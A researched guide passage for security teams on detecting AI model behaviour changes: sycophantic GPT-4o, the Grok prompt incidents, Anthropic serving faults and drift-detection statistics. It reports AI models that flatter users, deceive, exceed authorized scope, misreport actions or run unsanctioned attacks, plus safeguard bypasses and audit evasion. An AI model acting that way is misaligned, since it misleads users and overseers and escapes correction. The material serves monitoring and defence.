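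OpenAI's containment steps are a good example for other teams. It changed the system prompt first, as the fastest fix, and began restoring an earlier model the next day. A prompt change leaves the model itself alone, but its effect is limited. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt to reliably control nuanced behavior such as disagreeing gracefully, according to VentureBeat. A team that rewrites its prompt should therefore keep the ticket open until it has restored an earlier model or tested the new one properly. It should also save a sample of answers before the change, because the old behavior will be hard to reproduce afterwards and the team will need examples for comparison.

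### What a customer could have seen and done

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It also included too little detail in the release notes about what had changed. The company published a statement on its website late on April 29, when the rollback was complete or nearly complete. A customer that waited for notice from OpenAI would have learned of the incident at about the time it ended.

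Other signals were available sooner, including help desk tickets and public screenshots. An analyst who searched for the model's name after an odd complaint could have found other people describing the same thing. The most reliable signal would have come from a probe set, a fixed list of test prompts that the organization runs regularly to check whether the model's behavior has changed. For sycophancy, the prompts might include a bad business plan, a false statement made with confidence, and a message from someone about to resign in anger. A customer could have borrowed from syco-bench, a public benchmark that the developer Tim Duffy had already built. Memory sometimes made the behavior worse, so it would have made sense to run the prompts from an ordinary account as well as a fresh one.

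The failures in the screenshots were so blatant that a person comparing twenty answers from before the update with twenty from after it would probably have seen the difference. Smaller shifts call for statistical tests. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, argued at the time that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that later models would flatter more skillfully. If so, April 2025 was an easy case, and a SOC that relies on users to notice problems will miss harder ones.

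Customers could not have retrained the model or reversed the update. Their options depended on how they obtained the model, as the table shows.

| How the organization gets the model | Does a vendor's update reach it? | What the customer can do at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made product, such as ChatGPT | Yes, and the customer cannot choose a snapshot | Warn staff, add standing instructions, suspend sensitive uses, or change product |
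| API, through an alias | Yes, when the vendor points the alias at a new version | Switch to a fixed snapshot |
| API, through a fixed snapshot | Not while the vendor keeps the snapshot available | Stay on it, and test the next version before moving |
| The organization's own machines | No | Restore an earlier copy of the model |

A company whose staff used ChatGPT would have gained the most from suspending sensitive uses. A flattering assistant could do much more harm when an employee asks whether a contract is safe to sign than when one wants help with a birthday speech. The company could also have told staff to ask for the strongest objections to an idea instead of an opinion on it. This might have helped somewhat, though Jang's remark about system prompts suggests that instructions alone would not have solved the problem.

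Work also remains after a rollback, because restoring the model doesn't undo advice that people have already taken. An organization with good records could have listed the decisions in which the assistant played a part between April 24 and April 29, and asked someone to review the important ones. The review would check what employees came to believe, much as security teams check what an intruder read or altered after a breach.

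VentureBeat also reports that analysts were telling companies to ask vendors how they tune a model's personality, how often they change it and whether the customer can reverse the change. The advice also included writing audits and behavioral testing into contracts and having data scientists track "agreeableness drift" alongside error rates. A large bank may get such terms, but a small firm that pays by credit card probably won't and would have to rely on its own probe set.

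The same article also suggests running an open model in-house, where no vendor can push an update. That model could still flatter users. It may have been sycophantic when its developer released it, and a company that tunes it on its own users' ratings could repeat OpenAI's mistake with fewer people to catch it.

### What pinning protects against

Pinning a model, which means requesting one fixed snapshot by name instead of an alias or a default, is the best single control against an incident like this one. An application pinned to an older snapshot of GPT-4o would have kept using it while ChatGPT changed. Pinning also helps with diagnosis. If a pinned application starts to flatter people, a new model version is an unlikely cause, so the analyst can first check the prompt, the documents and the serving stack, any of which can produce a fault that resembles an update.

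Pinning protects the customer only until the vendor retires the snapshot. It postpones a change of model and lets the customer prepare for it, but the postponed change can be larger. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A customer that skips five such updates will get their combined effect all at once when it changes models, and will find it harder to tell which update caused a problem.

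Customers who pin a model snapshot also miss repairs. When OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back, ChatGPT users got the better version automatically, but a company that has pinned a faulty snapshot keeps the fault until someone notices and moves the application to another version. The SOC's inventory should therefore include a review date for each pinned model, set well before the model is retired.

An engineer who writes an alias such as chat-latest into the code may believe they have pinned a version when they haven't, so someone has to check the vendor's documentation for every model name in use. A company has even less control over an assistant that its staff use inside a ready-made chat or office product, because the supplier usually decides when the model changes and the company can only watch for it.

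Before an incident, the organization should know how much notice the vendor gives before retiring a snapshot, where it announces changes to an alias, and how long the previous version stays available. If the previous version is no longer available, the team can't follow a playbook instruction to "roll back the model."

### Behavior as a reason to hold a launch

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came only from proxy measurements or qualitative signals and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to announce all updates to ChatGPT's models, including those that seemed subtle.

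A model's behavior can now stop its release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, a useful quality that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized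 behavior.

Canceling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is a real change from 2025, when OpenAI's deception tests rarely blocked a launch, but it is only partial evidence that the company has kept its promise. Astra failed tests that OpenAI had already built. The hard part of the promise is to stop a launch when a model passes its tests and only a few people are worried, which was the situation with the GPT-4o update. Astra was also a prominent new model, while OpenAI had thought the GPT-4o update too minor to announce. Small updates are the most likely to reach customers unnoticed, and one canceled launch shows little about how carefully OpenAI now reviews them.

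Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision to scrap the model but objects that OpenAI was the one to make it. Jackson argues that companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models, that competitors may be less careful, and that governments should assess whether a model is safe enough to release. The article also mentions a UK AI Security Institute report on the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A vendor's decision to shelve one model is not evidence that the model a customer already runs is well behaved.

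Despite the shelving, OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the failings. It released GPT-6.2 in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes a section titled "Blocker Deception". A company that upgrades should read such sections before it writes its probe set, since they show what problems the vendor has been looking for. It should also keep its current model in service until it has tested the replacement, because a vendor can now withdraw a launch date a few days beforehand.

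### A change ordered by the government

In June 2026, many organizations lost access to a model because of a government order rather than a vendor's plans. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* explains that the company disabled both models for every customer in order to comply. Its other models remained available. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*.

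Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which kept users from the stronger hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic called the method narrow and said other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. Customers had no say in the matter and almost no warning. Pinning a snapshot did not help them because that snapshot was no longer available.

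In a SOC, an event like this first appears as a wave of failed requests on a Friday evening. It looks like an outage or an expired key, so the analyst may hand it to the infrastructure team. The behavioral risk comes from whatever replaces the missing model. ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, had a development workflow that was going well on Fable 5 and stopped when the model disappeared. Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the obvious substitutes, were much less accurate at the task. If an application switches to a substitute automatically, users notice only that the assistant has suddenly become worse or different, and they complain in the same vague terms as ChatGPT users did in April 2025.

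An organization can prepare by choosing the substitute in advance, running its probe set on that model too, and deciding which tasks should stop altogether if the main model is unavailable. The application should also record which model produced each answer, so that an analyst on Monday can quickly tell Friday's complaints about Fable 5 from Saturday's complaints about its replacement.

The government lifted the restrictions after about three weeks, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to the German broadcaster DW. It came back with a new safety classifier, which screens requests for possible misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Customers who switched back immediately saw the same model name as in early June but got more refusals. A team that had closed its ticket when access returned would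 have had to open another for the refusals.

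## Changed behavior from an unchanged model: xAI's instructions and Anthropic's serving faults

When Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier, users got more refusals from a model that had not changed. Changes around a model can have far larger effects. In 2025 the chatbot Grok twice began posting political or extremist material because of the instructions it received, and Anthropic's Claude gave worse answers for weeks because of faults in the systems that served it. Restoring an earlier model would have fixed none of these problems. The analyst has to find which part of the system caused the problem to know who should act and what they should change.

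### Grok in May 2025: an edit that bypassed review

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok kept raising disputed claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of the questions was a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics.

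xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat printed in full, was that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt edits. Newsday (2025) reports that the person was an xAI employee. xAI did not name anyone or explain how the edit got past review.

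The symptom fits a bad line in a system prompt, which can push the same subject into replies on unrelated topics such as baseball and business software. A jailbreak would normally affect only the conversation in which it occurred.

xAI gave the time of the edit in Pacific Standard Time, although California was on daylight time in May, so the edit may have happened an hour earlier than stated. An analyst who takes the stated time literally could check the wrong login record. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of the replies within hours. Deleting harmful posts is reasonable containment, but only after the team has saved copies.

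In a reply to a user, Grok also generated the explanation that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts. That reply is not evidence of what happened, because a chatbot has no access to its operator's edit history unless someone supplies it. Grok may have been repeating posts on X.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

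### Grok in July 2025: old instructions return

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of its replies contained unprompted Nazi references. In a public statement, xAI (2025) traced the behavior to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update changed code that prepares requests before the model receives them, and unexpectedly added a set of obsolete instructions.

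xAI's engineers found the harmful lines through ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether the result changes. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The effect was that Grok matched whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. None of the lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so a search of the prompt for offensive words would have found nothing.

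xAI staff saw the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, but they did not disable the bot on X until 3:13 p.m. Even if they noticed just before noon, Grok kept posting for more than three hours afterwards. Switching it off first would have done xAI little harm, since staff could investigate without the bot posting publicly.

xAI said that no other service using its Grok models was affected, which is good evidence that the fault lay outside the model. But people offered other explanations at the time. Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been too compliant to user prompts. PolitiFact pointed to a change in Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 12, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" and said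 that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem.

These explanations can all be partly true. The old instructions probably drew out tendencies the model already had, and the weekend's prompt change may have made the behavior worse. For triage, responders need to know which change would stop the harm soonest, and deleting a few lines of instructions is much faster than retraining a model. xAI's account is the most specific, though outsiders could not repeat its tests.

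Willison looked for the line about political correctness in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and the old instructions had entered through code. An analyst who compared only the approved prompt with last week's version would have wrongly ruled out the instructions as the cause. The application therefore needs to log the complete text it sends to the model.

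The remedies xAI announced in May focused on people editing the prompt, so they may not have covered a code update that added text to it. In July, members of Congress wrote to xAI to ask which of the promised checks it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office).

"MechaHitler" soon reappeared in replies from xAI's new model, Grok 4, when users asked for its surname. According to xAI's July 15 explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor. The cause was now in the search results, though an analyst who saw the reply might have reopened the July 8 ticket and looked for the old instructions. After a public incident, a team should expect coverage of it to appear in what the model retrieves.

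### Similar posts, different incidents

In both May and July, the SOC's first alert would have been a screenshot of Grok posting something inflammatory. The first steps in both cases are to save the posts and the full input and then take the bot offline, but the later steps differ.

The May edit was a security incident because someone changed a production system without permission. It would meet NIST's definition even if the person had a valid login, since that definition includes breaches of security policy. The SOC should keep the case and find out which account made the edit, whether its owner was using it, and what else the account changed. Removing the line from the prompt ends the harm to users but doesn't remove the person's access.

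By xAI's account, the July update was a faulty change. The developers who own the code should remove the old instructions, test the repair and work out why their release checks missed the problem. xAI did much of this, and its tests included simulations of the threads that had triggered Grok's behavior. Treating the engineer who released the update as a suspected intruder would waste time and discourage people from reporting their own mistakes.

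The quickest way to tell such cases apart is to look for the change record. If an authorized person made the change and someone approved it, a fault is more likely. If there is no record, the SOC should treat the change as hostile until someone explains it. This rule will sometimes be wrong, because hurried engineers skip reviews and a malicious employee can get a bad change approved.

The July incident also shows how a fault can attract abuse. xAI said it disabled Grok because of "increased abusive usage", and an analyst reviewing that traffic would have seen many users deliberately provoking the bot. Blocking them would have reduced bad replies but left the instructions that made the abuse easy in place.

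### Anthropic's three serving faults

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs and denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The earliest was a routing fault. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens, which made the answers worse. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, accidentally sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16%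 in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and extended it to all platforms by September 18.

The second bug, which corrupted output, began on August 25, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic did not publish the percentage of requests affected.

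The remaining bug affected how the software chose each token. Claude samples only from the most likely tokens, which together usually account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Finding those tokens takes time because the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k. Any errors it made were supposed to be limited to the least likely tokens. But a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results.

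An earlier workaround had been hiding this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added the workaround. Its engineers later traced the problem to mismatched numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens highest. On August 26 the engineers deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

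This token selection fault affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that the servers process together). It also depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, then switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient. Reversing the change without reproducing the fault was sensible, since waiting could have left users with bad answers for weeks.

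Anthropic described garbled text and weaker answers, which don't resemble a model starting to praise Hitler, so the case is only indirect evidence that a serving fault can look like value drift. In principle, though, if the most likely first token of an answer would begin a refusal and the serving software drops that token, the model may comply instead. A user would then reasonably conclude that the model had become more permissive.

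### Normal test results and contradictory complaints

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and released changes to small groups first, but these checks did not show the decline that users reported. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token early in an answer may not spoil the result. The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose the model normally gets 80% of a 1,000-question test right. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong server and the model failed all of them, its score would fall by only about 0.6 points, while chance alone moves the score by more than a point from one run to the next.

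A 16% routing fault should be much easier to detect, but only if test requests go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It has also developed more sensitive evaluations to tell a working implementation from a broken one.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic was relying too heavily on evaluations and was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code directly. Hearn has a point, because checking whether the software kept the most probable token is far more precise than checking whether Claude still writes good essays. However, a unit test that runs the code in isolation could easily miss a bug that depends on batch size and earlier operations.

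Users' reports conflicted because their experiences differed widely. The routing was "sticky", so someone whose request reached a wrong server would probably reach it again with each follow-up. If every user sent 50 requests and 0.8% of all requests went wrong independently, about a third of users would get at least one bad answer, and few would get more than one or two. If each user instead stayed on one server throughout, with the same overall error rate, 1 user in 125 would get only bad answers and the rest would get none. Anthropic's routing lay somewhere between these extremes. Around 30% of the people who used its coding agent, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

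The faults also varied by platform. Misrouting also affected Amazon Bedrock, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic there, and the share on Google Cloud's Vertex AI was below 0.0004%. The other two faults did not reach outside platforms. Two companies using the same model in the same week could have disagreed in good faith about whether anything was wrong.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company also lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

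Anthropic told customers about the faults in stages. The first notice, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, described a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1's quality that ended on August 28. The dates match the output corruption fault, which continued in Sonnet 4 for several more days. On September 9, Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved bugs and said the company was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, the page added Opus 3 to the affected models, after user reports matched the token selection fault. A customer that closed its tickets at the first "resolved" notice would have closed them too early.

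Faults that produce error messages usually get a much faster response. In January 2026, mismatched settings overloaded some of Anthropic's servers, and Opus 4.5 users saw more errors. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports a total disruption of about two hours. The routing fault, which produced poor answers instead of errors, had lasted about a month.

### Claude Code in 2026: the product around the model

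Complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 sounded much like those caused by server faults the previous summer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the 2026 complaints to three changes to the product and says the API was unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons before answering | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
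| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| New system prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell; one evaluation dropped by 3% |

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without seeing a problem. It found the 3% drop only when it ran broader evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. The session bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, partly because it occurred only in sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact version that customers get.

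The company's explanation also changed. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's executives first attributed the complaints to changes in speed and token use announced in its public changelog, and only later described three engineering missteps. A changelog lists what the vendor meant to do, so the entry for a feature that tidies up idle sessions won't include the unintended effect of making the model lose track of its task.

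Each deletion caused by the session bug also forced the system to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused, and Anthropic believes this is why some people hit their usage limits sooner than expected. An analyst who receives a vague complaint about quality should therefore check whether cost, speed or token counts changed at the same time.

Some investigations find no dominant cause. After OpenAI looked into similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported a mixture of smaller faults and shifts in behavior over time. In January 2026 an outside user reported another fault, in the Codex program that runs on users' own computers. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026) reported that this fault had been present since October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings.

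### Finding the layer

The table sets out a differential diagnosis, in which the analyst lists the possible causes and looks for evidence that distinguishes them. The last column shows who is usually responsible for the repair. If someone made the change without permission, the SOC keeps the case regardless of which layer was changed.

| Layer | Evidence that points to it | Check that counts against it | Usual owner |
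|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Starts when an alias moves or an update ships; unrelated customers report it; persists without the system prompt and on other hosts | The previous snapshot behaves the same way | Vendor |
| System prompt | Starts suddenly across one application; one subject or style recurs; other applications are normal | It persists with the last good prompt | Whoever runs the application |
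| Code that builds the request | Looks like a prompt fault, but the approved prompt is unchanged; starts with a software release | The full text sent to the model matches the approved version | Application developers |
| Retrieved documents or search | Only certain questions trigger it; answers echo a source | It persists with retrieval off | Owner of the documents or search tool |
| Memory and session history | Affects certain accounts, or long or resumed sessions | It appears in a fresh session on a new account | Application or product team |
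| Product settings | Affects one product while the API is normal; starts with a product release | It appears through the API with the same settings | Product's supplier |
| Filters | More refusals or missing answers; the rest are unchanged | Filter logs show no action on the affected requests | Whoever runs the filter |
| Serving stack | Affects a small, uneven share; varies by region, hardware or platform; the same prompt works and then fails | Another host serving the same snapshot has the same failure rate | Vendor or cloud host |

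The analyst should change one layer at a time. To test the prompt, restoring last week's version is usually better than removing the prompt, because removing it also takes away the assistant's role and limits. Customers can do neither in most ready-made products, and they may not even be able to read the prompt. In mid-2025 neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind published the system prompts of its most advanced systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

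Complaints can rise weeks after a fault begins. An analyst who matched the August 29 complaints to that day's load-balancing change would have found the event that made the routing fault worse, but the fault was already more than three weeks old. Reversing the change would have helped contain the fault but not fully repaired it. The list of possible causes should go back several weeks and include changes considered routine.

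For a customer that rents its model, trying the same snapshot through another endpoint is probably the most informative check. In late August 2025, a company with access to Sonnet 4 both directly and through Bedrock could have compared the two and moved its traffic to Bedrock if the answers there were better. But detecting a rare fault takes many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a customer needs 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, compared with 18 if 16% are misrouted. Because of the sticky routing, each request would have needed a new session. Detecting the fault would also have taken more requests than these figures, since a misrouted request can still produce a decent answer.

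One fault may not explain every complaint. The routing fault affected only Sonnet 4, so it could not have caused a bad answer from Opus 4.1 on August 26. Before closing the incident, the analyst should set aside any complaints whose date, model or platform doesn't fit the known cause. If there are several of these, there is probably a second fault.

When the evidence points to a layer the vendor controls, the customer can't fix the fault but can help the vendor find it faster. A useful report gives the exact time in UTC, the model name, the platform, the settings and how often the fault occurs. It should also include the conversation if the customer is free to share it, since the vendor's engineers may not be able to open it otherwise.

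## How to tell whether a model has changed: the detection experiments

A customer that suspects a fault in the vendor's layers needs evidence that the model's answers have changed, and a few odd conversations are rarely enough. The customer can usually see only the prompts it sends and the responses it receives. Since 2023, researchers have developed several ways to test a model with only this access. The cheapest costs a few cents a year, but it can't tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

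### Two versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code, but it got better at questions that require several pieces of knowledge.

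The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of ability, after many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that couldn't do the task would score 100% if it called every number prime and 0% if it called every number composite. Even with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model could score about 50% by always giving the same answer. Some of the code also failed because of a change in behavior, since the newer versions put formatting marks around code that might otherwise have run.

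The objection is right about ability, but the change may still harm customers. An application that runs the model's code directly will break whether the model can no longer program or has started adding formatting marks. The analyst's report to the vendor should therefore describe how the answers changed, without saying whether the model's ability did.

Any such comparison also needs to allow for ordinary variation. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how often one version disagreed with itself when asked again, and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If a customer finds that 5% of answers differ from last week's, the model may not have changed.

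Kaplan also describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The 2023 versions had different names, but both of these tests used the same alias. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples of answers to a fixed set of prompts. The customer collects one sample from the live endpoint, the address that receives an application's requests, and uses the other as a reference. For an open model, the reference answers can come from a copy that the customer runs from the published weights. For a closed model, they can be answers the customer saved earlier from the same endpoint.

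The test then measures the distance between the samples. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and averages this count over pairs from the reference, pairs from the live endpoint, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. The distance is the reference average plus the live average, minus twice the mixed average. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two live answers, but a mixed pair matches at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If nothing had changed, mixed pairs would also match at about 12 positions and the distance would be close to zero.

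A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a distance of 6. The software pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of these shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, a distance that large would be rare without a real change, and the customer can report a p-value of 0.01.

In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. The changes included watermarking and quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save money. The test could also detect that a Llama model had been trained further on computer code, even though the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

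Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven had a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. With a 5% false alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of the eleven. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have. However, these differences do not show that customers got worse answers.

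### Watching for change every hour

Some APIs also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the token itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and requests a single token in reply. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the servers process each request alongside others. The test therefore averages them over several requests, measures how much the averages have changed, and uses a permutation test to judge whether the change is larger than expected by chance.

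The detection experiments compared three methods of detecting small, deliberate changes to five open models. The accuracy figure in the table is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume a test every hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What each test uses | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | A one-letter prompt and a one-token reply | 0.915 | $0.14 |
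| Algebra benchmark | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

Model Equality Testing did badly here partly because many of the changes were tiny, in some cases a single training step. Tracking could often detect even those.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, so nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. Of the four providers the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

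The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, 23% of reachable endpoints did. A provider can also make the one-token test impossible, as OpenAI did on OpenRouter in September 2025 by requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models. The test still worked on OpenAI's own API. Customers who can't use the method have to compare text, which can get expensive. DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

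### Looking for a substituted model

A provider could also save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider might avoid detection, for example by recognizing benchmark questions or randomly mixing answers from the two models. An accident can produce a similar mixture, as when Anthropic's routing error sent a small share of requests to the wrong servers.

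A substitute model that answers only some requests is hard to detect with a squared distance like the one in Model Equality Testing. If the substitute answers every request, the distance is *D*. If it answers a share *s* of them, the average answer moves only *s* times as far, so the squared distance is *s*² × *D*. A substitute that handles 10% of requests therefore produces 1% of the full distance.

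An honest provider's settings can also look like model substitution when an audit compares the endpoint with a single reference setup. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several of these settings, which providers usually don't document, including the temperature, repetition penalties and a default system prompt.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of cases in which a different base model was answering and only 8% of cases with a small change in temperature. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was using a different level of reasoning effort. The audit's estimate of how much traffic had been diverted better distinguished a real substitution, at 53%, from a change in effort, at 14%.

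Customers who have the model's weights can run a stronger check, the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) summarizes. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks whether the API's answers rank among the local ones as they would if both came from the same model. Customers of closed models can't do this, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that audits based only on outputs are often not robust to realistic substitution. If a test suggests that the model has changed, the customer has good reason to ask the vendor what changed but weak grounds for alleging fraud.

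### How many answers a test needs

None of these methods measures whether a model lies more often or gives in to users more easily. To measure either, the customer needs a probe set and enough answers to distinguish a real increase from random variation.

Suppose an assistant gives bad advice in 2% of answers, and the customer wants to know if an update has raised this to 5%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of that size. If *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one, the number of answers needed from each version is approximately:

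*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The first term is 7.84, the term in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0475 = 0.0671, and the divisor is 0.03² = 0.0009. The test therefore needs about 590 answers from each version. At GPT-4.1's price of $12 per million tokens of output, 590 answers of 300 tokens would cost about $2, before grading.

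| Change in the rate of bad answers | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | about 30 |
| 2% to 5% | about 590 |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | about 4,000 |
| 0.2% to 0.5% | about 6,100 |
| 0.02% to 0.05% | about 61,000 |

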